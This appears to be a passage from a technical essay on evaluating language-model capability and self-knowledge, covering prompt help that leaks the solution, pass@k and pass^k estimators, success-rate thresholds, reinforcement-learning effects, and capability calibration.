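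When a user in a chat window asks "Can you solve this?", "you" naturally means whatever will work on the problem if the user goes ahead, with the tools it has in that chat. I would be surprised if it meant the weights, which can't reply without a sampling procedure and a computer to run it. The distinction matters if a perfect filter blocks every answer of some kind. Harding and Sharadin say that the model then keeps its general capability while the model and filter together lack it, but the user will get no answer whichever one "you" means.

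### When the prompt contains the solution

A model that uses Python still has to write the program, but a prompt can contain ideas that the model would never have had. Harding and Sharadin allow a prompting strategy to be any function from queries to inputs. Their definition therefore allows the person writing the prompt to solve the problem first and include the solution.

They see the danger. They mention a prompt that lets the model succeed by repeating what the user has told it, and they argue that the test for trying excludes such cases. Whether it does depends on how the tester makes the changes. One way is to edit the question in the finished prompt and leave everything else alone. The other is to change the query and let the prompting strategy write a new prompt. The table shows what a model that follows instructions would probably output for 24 + 34, where the right answer is 58:

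| Help that came with "What is 23 + 34?" | Only the question edited | Whole prompt rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| "Output 57", whatever the query | 57 | 57 |
| "Output" followed by the correct sum, which the prompt writer works out for each query | 57 | 58 |
| "20 + 30 = 50 and 3 + 4 = 7. Now combine them." | 57 or 58 | 58 |
| "Add the tens, add the units, then combine them." | 58 | 58 |

If the tester rewrites the whole prompt, a model that just copies the correct sum passes. Harding and Sharadin's own examples edit the finished text, which catches the copying. Editing the finished text doesn't give a clear result for the half-finished calculation, because the model might follow either the question or the hint. It also can't catch a model that uses the general method, because that model really is adding.

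That seems fine for addition, which people also learn by being taught a method, but less so for a hard problem. Suppose an expert solves the invented problem, breaks the solution into twenty easy steps, and writes a prompt that tells the model how to carry out each step for any numbers in the question. The success rate without Python might rise from 0.30 to 0.95. The output changes correctly when the numbers change, and rewording makes no difference. The model passes the test, and the definition requires only one set of conditions. By this standard, a model that can follow simple instructions can solve almost any problem whose solution somebody else can break into simple steps. The test shows that the output depends on the problem in the right way, but it doesn't show who found the method.

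Every prompt contains some help, so banning help altogether would go too far. "Check your work" is help, and so are solved examples of other problems. But nobody should write or choose the prompt using the solution to the problem being tested, or anything derived from it. The tester could follow this rule by fixing the prompt before seeing the problem. The rule must also apply to automated searches. A program that tries a thousand prompts and keeps the one that produces the right answer is using the answer key, even if none of the prompts looks like a hint. It should instead choose among prompts by testing them on other problems.

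The same limit applies to some help given outside the original prompt. Telling a model that its last answer was wrong, as McFadyen and colleagues did in one of their conditions, passes on information from the answer key, so it is fair only if the eventual user could do the same. A Python interpreter is usually acceptable because it has no information about the problem until the model writes code. A search engine is harder to classify because it might find a published solution. The model can then supply the answer, but whether it has solved the problem depends on what the person asking meant by "solve".

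This limit still allows a detailed method for a whole class of problems, even if the model does little more than follow it. I see no principled point at which such a method becomes too much help, so it is best to include the method in the claim and say that the model can solve the problem when given this method. It would also help to try the same prompt on a much weaker model. If that model does nearly as well, the method probably accounts for most of the success.

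Safety evaluators may have good reason to allow more help, because an attacker could be an expert who already knows part of the solution. Harding and Sharadin separate claims about what a model can do from claims about what a user can do with it. In their example, inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware using a model that can't create malware by itself. The twenty-step prompt supports the second kind of claim, because it shows that an expert who already has the solution can get the model to carry it out. It provides very little evidence about whether the model would produce a solution for a user who doesn't have one.

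## How do the number of attempts and the required success rate change the answer?

Once the prompt, reasoning budget and tools are fixed, the model has a single success rate, p, on the invented problem, but p alone doesn't settle whether the model can solve it. One person may accept a single success in a hundred attempts while another requires five successes in a row, so they can give opposite answers for the same p.

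### At least one success, or nothing but successes

Suppose the model makes k attempts, each starting afresh under the same conditions, so that no attempt affects another. Each one fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The chance that all k attempts succeed is

pass^k = p^k.

For a single attempt, both equal p. As k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. For the invented problem, the figures are:

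| Setting | p | At least one success in 10 | At least one success in 100 | Five successes out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.87 | 0.000000003 |
| The model may reason in writing first | 0.30 | 0.97 | almost 1 | 0.002 |
| The model may reason and use a Python tool | 0.70 | almost 1 | almost 1 | 0.17 |

A model that must answer immediately will probably answer correctly at least once in 100 attempts, while the same model with Python will probably fail at least once in five attempts. The formulas assume independent attempts, so they don't apply when the model's earlier failures are in its context.

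Research on programming made pass@k popular, because a programmer can run several candidate programs and keep one that works. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used pass@k to test Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing Python. On three example problems in the paper, Codex had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. Even at a rate of 0.005, it would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

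*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work such as customer service, where an agent handles the same kind of request repeatedly. GPT-4o completed about 61 per cent of the simulated retail requests in a single attempt, but its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If its success rate had been 0.61 on every request, pass^8 would have been 2 per cent. GPT-4o must therefore have been very reliable on some requests and much less so on others. This is why researchers calculate pass@k and pass^k for each problem before averaging.

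### Estimating the two measures

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate pass@k from n recorded attempts, of which c are correct. Putting c/n into the formula in place of p gives estimates that are too low on average.

Suppose that p, the chance of success on each attempt, is 0.5 and a tester makes two attempts. The true pass@2, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds, is 0.75. The tester will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and two successes a quarter of the time. Using the observed success rate as p in the formula 1 − (1 − p)² gives estimates of 0, 0.75 and 1 in these cases, which average 0.625.

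Chen and colleagues' estimator is right on average:

pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from the n recorded ones, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k that are all wrong. The estimate is the share of groups of k that contain at least one success. In the example, it is 0, 1 and 1 in the three cases, and the weighted average is 0.75.

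Yao and colleagues give the matching estimator for pass^k, C(c, k) / C(n, k). Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, note that the obvious method errs in the other direction here, making agents look more consistent than they are. In the example, it averages 0.375 when the true pass^2 is 0.25.

### Why enough attempts make almost anything solvable

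If p is above zero, (1 − p)^k shrinks towards zero as k grows, so pass@k tends to 1 however small p is. If p is one in a million, about 700,000 attempts give an even chance of success. Pass@k also tends to 1 for UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary program that picks every token at random, although it would need an enormous number of attempts to produce a proof.

Random guessing succeeds in far fewer attempts when a problem has few plausible answers. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on probability problems whose correct answers took only 30 different values across the test set. With 8,192 attempts per problem, its pass@k reached 1. But someone picking at random from those 30 values would have a 97 per cent chance of hitting the right one within 100 guesses. The perfect score is therefore very little evidence that the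 model can work out probabilities.

When a model rarely solves a problem, though, its correct answers aren't always lucky guesses. A program that passes a thorough set of tests is very unlikely to be one. In mathematics, researchers can check by reading the reasoning. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for 25 school mathematics problems that a model had solved, but in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. For 24 of these, at least one attempt contained correct reasoning.

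### Requiring a minimum success rate

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure that excludes rare successes. Cover@τ is the share of problems that the model solves with a single-attempt success rate of at least τ:

Cover@τ = (number of problems with p ≥ τ) / (total number of problems).

For a single problem, this amounts to Jaster's success view with τ as the threshold. For the invented problem, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 makes written reasoning enough for a "yes", and raising it to 0.8 makes the answer "no" even with Python.

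Dragoi and colleagues illustrate the measure with two imaginary models. Model A has a success rate of 0.5 on every problem. Model B always solves half of the problems and never solves the other half.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| pass@10 | 0.999 | 0.5 |
| pass^10 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cover@0.8 | 0 | 0.5 |

Their average success rates are the same, but A can solve either twice as many problems as B or none at all, depending on the threshold. Milder versions of this occur in practice. Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several algorithms and tested each version on unfamiliar kinds of mathematics problems. Two versions had almost equal average success rates, 17.9 and 18.0 per cent. With the threshold at a fifth of attempts, the first solved more problems (22.7 against 20.3 per cent), but with the threshold at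 four fifths, the second solved more (15.4 against 12.0 per cent).

They also prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k − 1) · Cover@τ dτ.

The integral weights each threshold τ by k(1 − τ)^(k − 1), so the total weight on thresholds below t is 1 − (1 − t)^k. For a single problem, Cover@τ is 1 for thresholds up to p and 0 above p, so the integral equals the total weight below p, which is 1 − (1 − p)^k, or pass@k. Averaging over problems gives the general result.

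When k is 1, all thresholds count equally in pass@k. When k is 10, about 65 per cent of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.1, and when k is 100, more than 99 per cent falls below 0.05. A high pass@100 therefore shows mainly that the model solves many problems at least a few per cent of the time. pass^k is also an average of Cover@τ, but its weight is kτ^(k − 1), so high thresholds count more.

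### Picking out the correct answer

pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of the k attempts is correct, even if the user has no idea which one. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, distinguish coverage, which is how often the attempts include a correct answer, from precision, which is how often one can identify it. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another small model, attempt mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. Between 100 and 10,000 attempts, coverage rose from 82.9 to 98.4 per cent. But when they chose a final answer by majority vote, or with a second model trained to score answers, accuracy rose by less than one point, from 40.5 to 41.4 per cent at best.

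Majority voting picks the answer that comes up most often. *Inference Scaling Laws* showed in 2024 that its accuracy converges to a limit as the number of attempts grows, and that this limit depends only on how often the model gives each answer. Suppose the model gives the right answer to the invented problem in 30 per cent of attempts, which gives the same pass@k whatever its wrong answers are. If no single wrong answer comes up more than 10 per cent of the time, a vote over enough attempts will almost certainly be right. But if one wrong answer comes up 40 per cent of the time, a vote over enough attempts will almost certainly be wrong.

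With Python, voting is sure to help, because the model answers correctly more than half the time. The probability that at least three of five attempts are correct is 0.84, compared with 0.70 for a single attempt.

A checker, such as software tests or a program that verifies proofs, can do much better than voting because it can pick out a correct answer that appears only once. Chen and colleagues used a version of Codex to generate 100 programs for each of 164 problems. Choosing a program that passed the tests solved 77.5 per cent of the problems, whereas choosing the program with the highest average probability per token solved 44.5 per cent. They used the same tests to choose programs and to score them, so 77.5 per cent is what a perfect checker would achieve.

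An imperfect checker can be much less useful when successes are rare. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also one in twenty wrong ones, and the user stops at the first answer it accepts. If p is 0.02, 2 per cent of attempts are correct and 4.9 per cent (0.98 × 0.05) are wrong but accepted. The accepted answer is then right only 29 per cent of the time, and allowing more attempts doesn't raise that figure. With the same checker and a p of 0.30, the accepted answer is right 90 per cent of the time.

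### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

The choice of k, the number of attempts, is central to a dispute about how reasoning models learn. A base model has been trained only to predict text. Developers often then train it further with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model attempts many problems, a program checks the final answers, and the training makes successful attempts more likely.

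Yue and colleagues compared base models with trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points with 128 attempts each. The base models could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained models solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model's existing solutions more frequent, but teaches it no new ones and loses some it had. They found that distillation (training on a stronger model's written reasoning) did extend what a model could solve.

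Later experiments support part of this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. Given 64 attempts at each, the base model solved all 29. Milletarì and Kundu analysed a more recent model, Qwen-3.8-27b, using 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks from a benchmark introduced in *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026). Training raised the average success rate by between 4 and 15 points in all five areas of business. At k = 5 the trained model's lead was no longer statistically significant, and at k = 20 it had almost disappeared. This supports the claim that training mainly makes successes more frequent, but not the claim that it narrows what a model can solve, because the trained model did not fall behind.

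Dragoi and colleagues argue that the base models' lead at large k may reflect varied guessing more than reasoning. On a harder version of their probability problems, the base model was far ahead with many attempts, but its coverage dropped sharply once they required a success rate of just 2.5 per cent. This objection is strongest for short numerical answers. It doesn't explain why Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming, where guessing hardly ever works.

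Others think reinforcement learning can teach new solutions. *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three trained models kept a clear lead over their base versions as the number of attempts, k, grew. But the experiment stopped at k = 16, and the base models in Yue and colleagues' tests often needed more attempts than that to catch up. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that ordinary training has nothing to reinforce on a problem where every attempt fails, but argues that a suitable curriculum can overcome this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* also found a modest improvement in reasoning after much longer training.

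Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, offers a diagnosis that accounts for many of these results. It sorts problems by the base model's success rate:

| Group | Base model's p | Chance of at least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Solved easily | above 0.6 | almost 1 |
| Reachable | 0.1 to 0.6 | almost 1 |
| Boundary | about 0.002 to 0.1 | above 0.4 |
| Out of reach | below about 0.002 | 0.4 or less |

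Zhou argues that the losses occur mainly on boundary problems. Training in the experiments used groups of eight attempts per problem. If p is 0.01, about 92 per cent of these groups contain no success, so training rarely has a correct attempt to reinforce. Meanwhile, training on other problems makes the model's output less varied, and the rare correct solutions can disappear before training reinforces them.

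In these experiments, training raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems from 10.2 to 25.1 per cent. Its pass@256 fell from 69.1 to 68.3 per cent, which is within the usual variation between training runs. On boundary problems, however, pass@256 fell by 39 points. The number of lost problems is unclear, because one of the paper's tables lists about 650 lost boundary problems and another lists only about 200 lost problems of all kinds.

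Zhou also tried keeping the model close to its original behaviour on problems where eight attempts by the base model had all failed. This raised pass@1 to 29.0 per cent and pass@256 to 73.0 per cent, which suggests that the losses are avoidable. The evidence comes from one model and two mathematics tests, but it offers an explanation for the dispute. The trained model is nearly always the better choice for a user who gets one attempt, but a user with a reliable checker and hundreds of attempts may sometimes do better with the base model. On a boundary problem, training may change the right answer to "can you solve this?" from "yes" to "no".

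### What repeated failure proves

If a model fails all n attempts, the estimator gives a pass@k of 0 for every k up to n. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this doesn't show that p is zero, even though the usual estimate of the statistical error is also zero.

Medical researchers face the same problem when none of the patients in a small trial suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an upper limit for the true rate. With success rate p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95 per cent confidence:

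p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

| Failures in a row | Highest p still allowed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.030 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 |
| 10,000 | 0.0003 |

A single failure thus rules out very little, and even 100 failures allow a success rate as high as about 3 per cent. This limit is the rate at which 100 attempts would all fail 5 per cent of the time, so at that rate another 100 attempts would include at least one success with probability 0.95.

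Another 100 attempts may still be unlikely to produce a success, because p may be far below the limit. The chance depends on which values of p were plausible before any attempts were made. If all values between 0 and 1 were equally plausible, the chance would be about one half. It would be much lower for a problem that looked extremely hard.

GPT-5 failed each of ten FrontierMath problems 100 times. "No" is a safe answer if it gets one more attempt at any of them, but less safe if it gets another hundred. Together, the 1,000 failures limit the average success rate to about 0.3 per cent, but one of the problems could still have a rate of 3 per cent. These limits apply only to the conditions of the test.

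Testing more problems doesn't make up for too few attempts at each. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, prove that the overall results of n attempts per problem generally don't determine pass@k when k is greater than n, however many problems there are. For example, after one attempt per problem, the two imaginary models have each solved about half, but pass@2 is 0.75 for model A and 0.5 for model B.

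Singh and Singh also show how uncertain pass@1000 can be when each problem has been tried only 100 times. Suppose a model fails to solve half of a very large set of problems in 100 attempts each. Its pass@1000 could be as low as 0.5 if those problems are impossible for it, but would be 0.999 if all problems in the set have the same p. In Brown and colleagues' data, Llama-3-70B-Instruct failed to solve 87 of 140 competitive programming problems even after 10,000 attempts at each. We can't tell from these results which of the 87 the model would never solve and which it would solve once in 50,000 attempts.

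The same calculation applies when every attempt succeeds. After n successes in a row, the lowest success rate consistent with the results at 95 per cent confidence is 0.05^(1/n). A hundred successes in a row are therefore consistent with a failure rate as high as about 3 per cent. Three successes out of three, which Claw-Eval required to count a task as solved, are consistent with a success rate as low as about 37 per cent.

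## How have researchers decided what counts as the right answer?

Researchers who test a model's self-knowledge must choose how many attempts the answer key is based on and under what conditions the model makes them. If the model may only reply yes or no, they must also choose the success rate that counts as a "yes". Researchers have made these choices very differently, so the same performance can make "yes" the right answer in one test and "no" the right answer in another. In the many tests that use trivia questions, "the model knows the answer" means only that it can produce the answer when asked.

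### Thirty answers to each question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate P(IK), for "I know", the probability that they would answer a question correctly. For each question, the researchers sampled 30 answers at temperature 1 and used the share that were correct as the true value.

The prompts differed between tasks. Before each trivia question, the model saw ten other questions with their answers, mainly so that it would reply in the right format, because the grader compared strings of text. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the ten examples also contained written reasoning, so the model reasoned in each of its 30 attempts. It saw no examples before tasks that involved writing Python functions. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and read the estimate from it at the last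 token of the question, so on GSM8K the model had to predict, without reasoning first, how often it would succeed when it did reason.

Training needed no threshold for counting a question as known. If 20 of the model's 30 answers to a question were correct, the training data contained 20 copies of that question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know". But AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, requires questions to be split into two groups, so for testing the researchers counted a question as known if more than half of the answers were correct. Few GSM8K problems met that standard, and for some results the researchers lowered it to a quarter.

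A GSM8K problem that the model solved in 10 of its 30 attempts, a success rate of 33 per cent, would be unknown with the first threshold and known with the second. Lowering the threshold was a sensible way to get enough problems into both groups, and a model that gives higher estimates for the known group still shows some discrimination. But the choice wasn't based on any view about how often a model must succeed to count as able to solve a problem, so neither label is much use as the right answer to "can you solve this?"

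Kadavath and colleagues also describe an example from Owain Evans in which guessing looks like knowledge. The model has to name a composite integer from 1 to 100, meaning a product of two smaller whole numbers. Since 74 of these numbers are composite, a model that picks one at random will be right about three quarters of the time. With the threshold at a half, it will nearly always count as knowing the answer. Requiring ten correct answers out of ten would help, because random guessing would achieve that only about 5 per cent of the time. Comparing the success rate with what guessing would achieve would be better still, since no single threshold suits both this question and one with thousands of plausible answers.

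### Sorting questions into known and unknown

Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, used labels of this kind to teach models to refuse questions they couldn't answer. They sampled ten answers to each trivia question at temperature 1 and labelled the question known only if all ten were correct. For Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from Meta, 45 per cent of the test questions were labelled known. They also made versions of the dataset with lower thresholds, down to one correct answer in ten, and the share of known questions grew as the threshold fell.

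The labels had a large effect on the scores. A correct answer always earned a point, but a refusal earned one only if the question was labelled unknown. A model that refused everything would therefore have scored 55 per cent. The best trained model scored 79 per cent, so it had learnt something useful. But on Natural Questions, a harder set made from real Google searches, 75 per cent of the questions were labelled unknown, so refusing everything would have beaten the best trained model, which scored 72 per cent. Cheng and colleagues report that models became more truthful as the threshold rose, but part of the increase may come from the labels, because more refusals earn a point at a higher threshold.

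A threshold that makes sense for one use may not make sense for another. *KBM* (2024) sets it at 0.9 to train a small model that decides whether to answer a question directly or search the web first. If searching is easy and a wrong answer does serious harm, it is reasonable to search even when the model would be right four times in five. *BeHonest* (2024) is much more lenient. It counts a question as known if the model answers correctly at temperature zero. If the model fails or refuses, it gets another 20 attempts at temperature 0.7, and the question is "potentially" known if more than a quarter of them succeed. Thresholds are still in use. *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies one to models that answer questions about images.

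Some researchers set aside questions with mixed results. *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025) labels a question known if at least seven of the sampled answers are correct, labels it unknown if at least seven are wrong, and leaves out the rest. This produces two clearly different groups, which is useful for training, but a test of self-knowledge built this way would omit the questions on which "yes" and "no" are both defensible.

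*Refine Knowledge of Large Language Models via Adaptive Contrastive Learning* (2025) keeps these questions and uses two thresholds. It describes a question between them as one where the model "does not know that it knows" the answer. That seems to confuse unreliability with a lack of self-knowledge. A middling success rate shows that the model is unreliable on the question, but researchers would have to ask the model to find out whether it knows this about itself.

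On most of the tasks in a test, a model can succeed in some attempts and fail in others. In *Bank-World* (2026), four models attempted each of 25 banking tasks eight times. In one setting, the results were mixed on 11 to 19 of the tasks, depending on the model. The Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once and none of them all eight times. A researcher could therefore use the same 200 attempts to report that it can do 19 of the tasks or none.

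All these labels also depend on the prompt. *Assessing the Software Security Comprehension of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that a paraphrase can turn an answerable question into an unanswerable one. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) sorts questions into those the model answers correctly in any wording, those it answers correctly only in some wordings, and those it can't answer in any. Since nobody can try every wording, the paper proposes searching for the prompt that makes the correct answer most likely. This guards against calling a question unanswerable because of one unlucky phrasing, but the search uses the answer key to choose the prompt, which can give the model hidden help.

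### A single attempt as the key

When a model gets a single attempt at each task, researchers don't have to choose a threshold, because the result is either right or wrong. Barkan and colleagues used such results as the answer key for 1,140 Python tasks, and compared each model's average stated probability of success with the share of tasks it solved. Luck largely averages out in that comparison, but it still affects the answer recorded for each task.

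AwarenessBench, described earlier, also uses single attempts, on 198 questions from GPQA Diamond and 255 from Humanity's Last Exam. Li and colleagues ask for the yes or no in a separate dialogue that leaves out the model's worked answer. Otherwise, the model might judge that answer instead of its ability. The researchers repeat the procedure five times and average the scores.

This key has an implicit threshold. If the model solves a question with probability p and says "yes" with probability q, and the two are independent, its expected score is

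pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

When a model's success rate, p, is 0.30, always saying "no" scores 0.70, while saying "yes" 30 per cent of the time scores only 0.58. The best policy is to say "no" whenever p is below 0.5 and "yes" whenever it is above, so the test has an implicit threshold of 0.5.

Under the formula, a model that chooses between "yes" and "no" at random has a q of 0.5 and so an expected score of 0.5, whatever its success rate. Li and colleagues list a random baseline of 20.2 per cent for this task, which is too low for a yes-or-no judgement. A model that gets most of the questions wrong can score above 0.5 by always saying "no".

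The following table compares the keys. Its last column gives the label for a question that the model answers correctly in 30 per cent of attempts:

| Test | Attempts | Conditions | What counts as "yes" | Label at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues, most tasks | 30 | Temperature 1, usually ten examples | More than half correct | No |
| Kadavath and colleagues, some GSM8K results | 30 | Temperature 1, ten examples with reasoning | More than a quarter correct | Yes |
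| Cheng and colleagues | 10 | Temperature 1 | All correct | No |
| *BeHonest* | 1, then 20 more if it fails | Temperature 0, then 0.7 | First correct, or more than a quarter of the 20 | Yes, at least "potentially" |
| Barkan and colleagues | 1 | No reasoning budget | Correct | Depends on the attempt |
| Li and colleagues | 1, in each of five rounds | Temperature 0, or medium effort for reasoning models | Correct | Depends on the attempt |

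### Keys that need no success rate

Some questions about what a model can do can be answered without measuring its performance. AwarenessBench includes questions from the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. One question is whether a model would be more likely to persuade someone by replying thoughtfully to their messages or by relying on charm, wit and beauty. The first plan is the right answer because a language model is software and has no body. Li and colleagues used two sets of questions for this task and filtered one of them, keeping only questions about things that are impossible for a model. The reused questions therefore exclude problems that a model might or might not solve, so there was no need to choose a number of attempts or a threshold.

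Even for these questions, the right answer can depend on circumstances. Another example is whether the model can use the current conversation to change how it responds in future. "No" is right for a model whose weights stay fixed and that starts each conversation afresh. But if a chat service saves notes from one conversation and adds them to the next, "yes" is defensible.

Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Line of Duty*, did without an external key altogether. They asked each of five models to write 450 tasks that it considered feasible for itself and 450 that it considered infeasible, at temperature 1. They then gave it 400 of each and had it either attempt the task or declare it infeasible, at temperature zero. The key was the model's own earlier judgement. The highest agreement was 80 per cent, so even the best models contradicted themselves on a fifth of the tasks. (The abstract, which has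 leading models unsure of their capabilities more than 80 per cent of the time, seems to have the figure the wrong way round.)

When two judgements contradict each other like this under the same conditions, at least one must be wrong. But agreement is weak evidence that they are right, because any conclusive answer counted as treating the task as feasible, even if it was incorrect. A model that wrongly classified factorising enormous numbers as feasible, then confidently gave wrong factors, would count as perfectly consistent. The infeasible tasks also included malicious requests, so the score partly measures consistency about what a model will refuse, rather than what it can do.

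### The success rate itself as the key

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, drop the threshold and use the success rate itself. Let x be the question, f the model with its sampling settings, and y an answer. C(x, y) is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. The target is the expected accuracy,

μ(x, f) = the probability that C(x, y) = 1 when y is a random sample from f's answers to x.

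μ is the same quantity as the single-attempt success rate p, which Kadavath and colleagues estimated from 30 samples. Yang and colleagues use the term capability calibration when a stated confidence is judged against μ, and response calibration when it is judged against whether one particular answer is correct. Once an answer exists, it is either right or wrong, so the ideal confidence in it is 1 or 0. Before the model answers, the ideal confidence that it will answer correctly is μ.

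A single answer and a success rate can differ a lot in practice. When they compared the two for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on trivia questions, the questions with a wrong single answer had success rates across the whole range from 0 to 1. To estimate these rates, they sampled 100 answers to each question at the temperature each model's developer recommends, which was 0.6 for Olmo, 0.7 for Qwen3-8B (with reasoning mode off) and 1.0 for gpt-oss-20b.

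They score a confidence s by its squared error, known as the Brier score, where lower is better. The error is (s − μ)² if the key is the success rate and (s − C)² if the key is a single answer. Their decomposition theorem connects the two. Averaged over all questions,

loss against μ = expected loss against single answers − variance of correctness.

The proof for one question is short. Since C is either 0 or 1, C² equals C, and both have an average of μ. The expected value of (s − C)² is therefore s² − 2sμ + μ, while (s − μ)² expands to s² − 2sμ + μ². The difference is μ − μ², or μ(1 − μ), which is the variance of C.

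For the invented problem with written reasoning, μ is 0.30. A model that forecasts exactly 0.30 has an error of 0.49 when its answer turns out right and 0.09 when it turns out wrong. The expected loss is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21, even though no better forecast is possible. Against μ, the loss is zero. Other forecasts compare as follows:

| Forecast | Error if the answer is right | Error if the answer is wrong | Expected loss against one answer | Loss against μ |
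|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.49 |

The last two columns differ by 0.21 in every row because the variance doesn't depend on the forecast. Both keys therefore rank the forecasts in the same order on average, and 0.30 is the best forecast under either. Yang and colleagues prove that the two keys have different ideal confidences, but this holds only if the confidence in a single answer can depend on that answer, so it doesn't apply to a model that must commit to a forecast in advance. Given enough questions, a researcher could use single answers to find out which of two models better forecasts the same success rates.

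A single-answer key can't separate poor forecasting from luck, though. An expected loss of 0.21 is the best possible if μ is 0.30. If μ is 0.02, a perfect forecast has an expected loss of about 0.02, so a loss of 0.21 means the forecast was far off. The same problem affects comparisons between tests. On questions a model always or never answers correctly, a perfect forecaster has no loss under either key. On questions the model answers correctly half the time, the same forecaster loses 0.25 per question against single answers.

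Estimating μ from 100 samples introduces error, which raises the expected loss of every forecast by the same amount, μ(1 − μ)/100, or 0.0021 in the example.

### One success rate for each set of conditions

The definition of μ has no threshold, but μ still depends on the conditions under which the model answers. The question x is the whole input, and f includes the sampling settings and any reasoning the model may do. *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) makes part of this dependence explicit by estimating a separate success rate for each amount of information the model receives with a problem. It also notes that the rate applies to one particular way of producing answers.

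Yang and colleagues tested the effect of temperature by repeating three of their tests at half and a quarter of the recommended values. Average accuracy changed by at most 1.2 percentage points, but accuracy on individual questions changed more. For gpt-oss-20b on trivia questions, the root-mean-square difference between temperatures 1.0 and 0.25 was about 14 points, some of it due to sampling error. They conclude that capability calibration carries over from one temperature to another. That is fair for these tests, but it is weak evidence about changes such as adding written reasoning or Python, which can have far larger effects.

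The model may lack information about which conditions apply. In one of their methods for obtaining forecasts, Yang and colleagues show the model the question, ask "Are you able to answer the question correctly?", and use the probability it gives to "Yes" over "No". The prompt doesn't specify the temperature or how much reasoning the model may do. A model could misjudge its success rate because it has little information about its abilities, or because its forecast assumes a different setting.

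μ also doesn't show why a model succeeds. A model that picks numbers at random has a μ of 0.74 on the composite-integer question, so 0.74 would be a perfect forecast. That is enough for a user who only wants a correct answer, but a researcher who wants to know whether the model understands composite numbers needs other evidence.

For the invented problem, a forecast of 0.30 has no loss if the right answer is the model's success rate with written reasoning. The loss is about 0.08 if the right answer is its success rate when it must answer at once, and 0.16 if it is the rate when the model can also use Python. The theorem holds in all three settings, so it doesn't determine which success rate is the right answer, which depends on the conditions the person asking had in mind.

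## How well do models predict their own success under fixed conditions?

A model's forecasts of its own success can be too high or too low on average, or they can fail to separate the problems it solves from those it fails. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 problems. If it forecast 90 per cent for each of those 40 and 80 per cent for each of the others, its discrimination would be perfect, because every problem it solved had a higher forecast than every problem it failed. But its average forecast would be 84 per cent, so it would be overconfident by 44 percentage points. If it forecast 40 per cent for every problem, the average would be exactly right, but the forecasts would not help anyone choose which problems to attempt.

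Researchers measure overconfidence as the average forecast minus the success rate. They measure discrimination with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. In the example, AUROC is 1 for the forecasts of 90 and 80 per cent and 0.5 for the uniform ones. In studies that keep the conditions fixed and vary only the task, most models are overconfident, and their discrimination is usually better than chance but far from perfect.

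### Forecasts for 1,140 programming tasks

Barkan and colleagues gave models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. For each task, they told the model not to solve it and asked how likely it was to succeed in a single attempt. The prompt warned that a wrong "yes" could lead to a very costly mistake.

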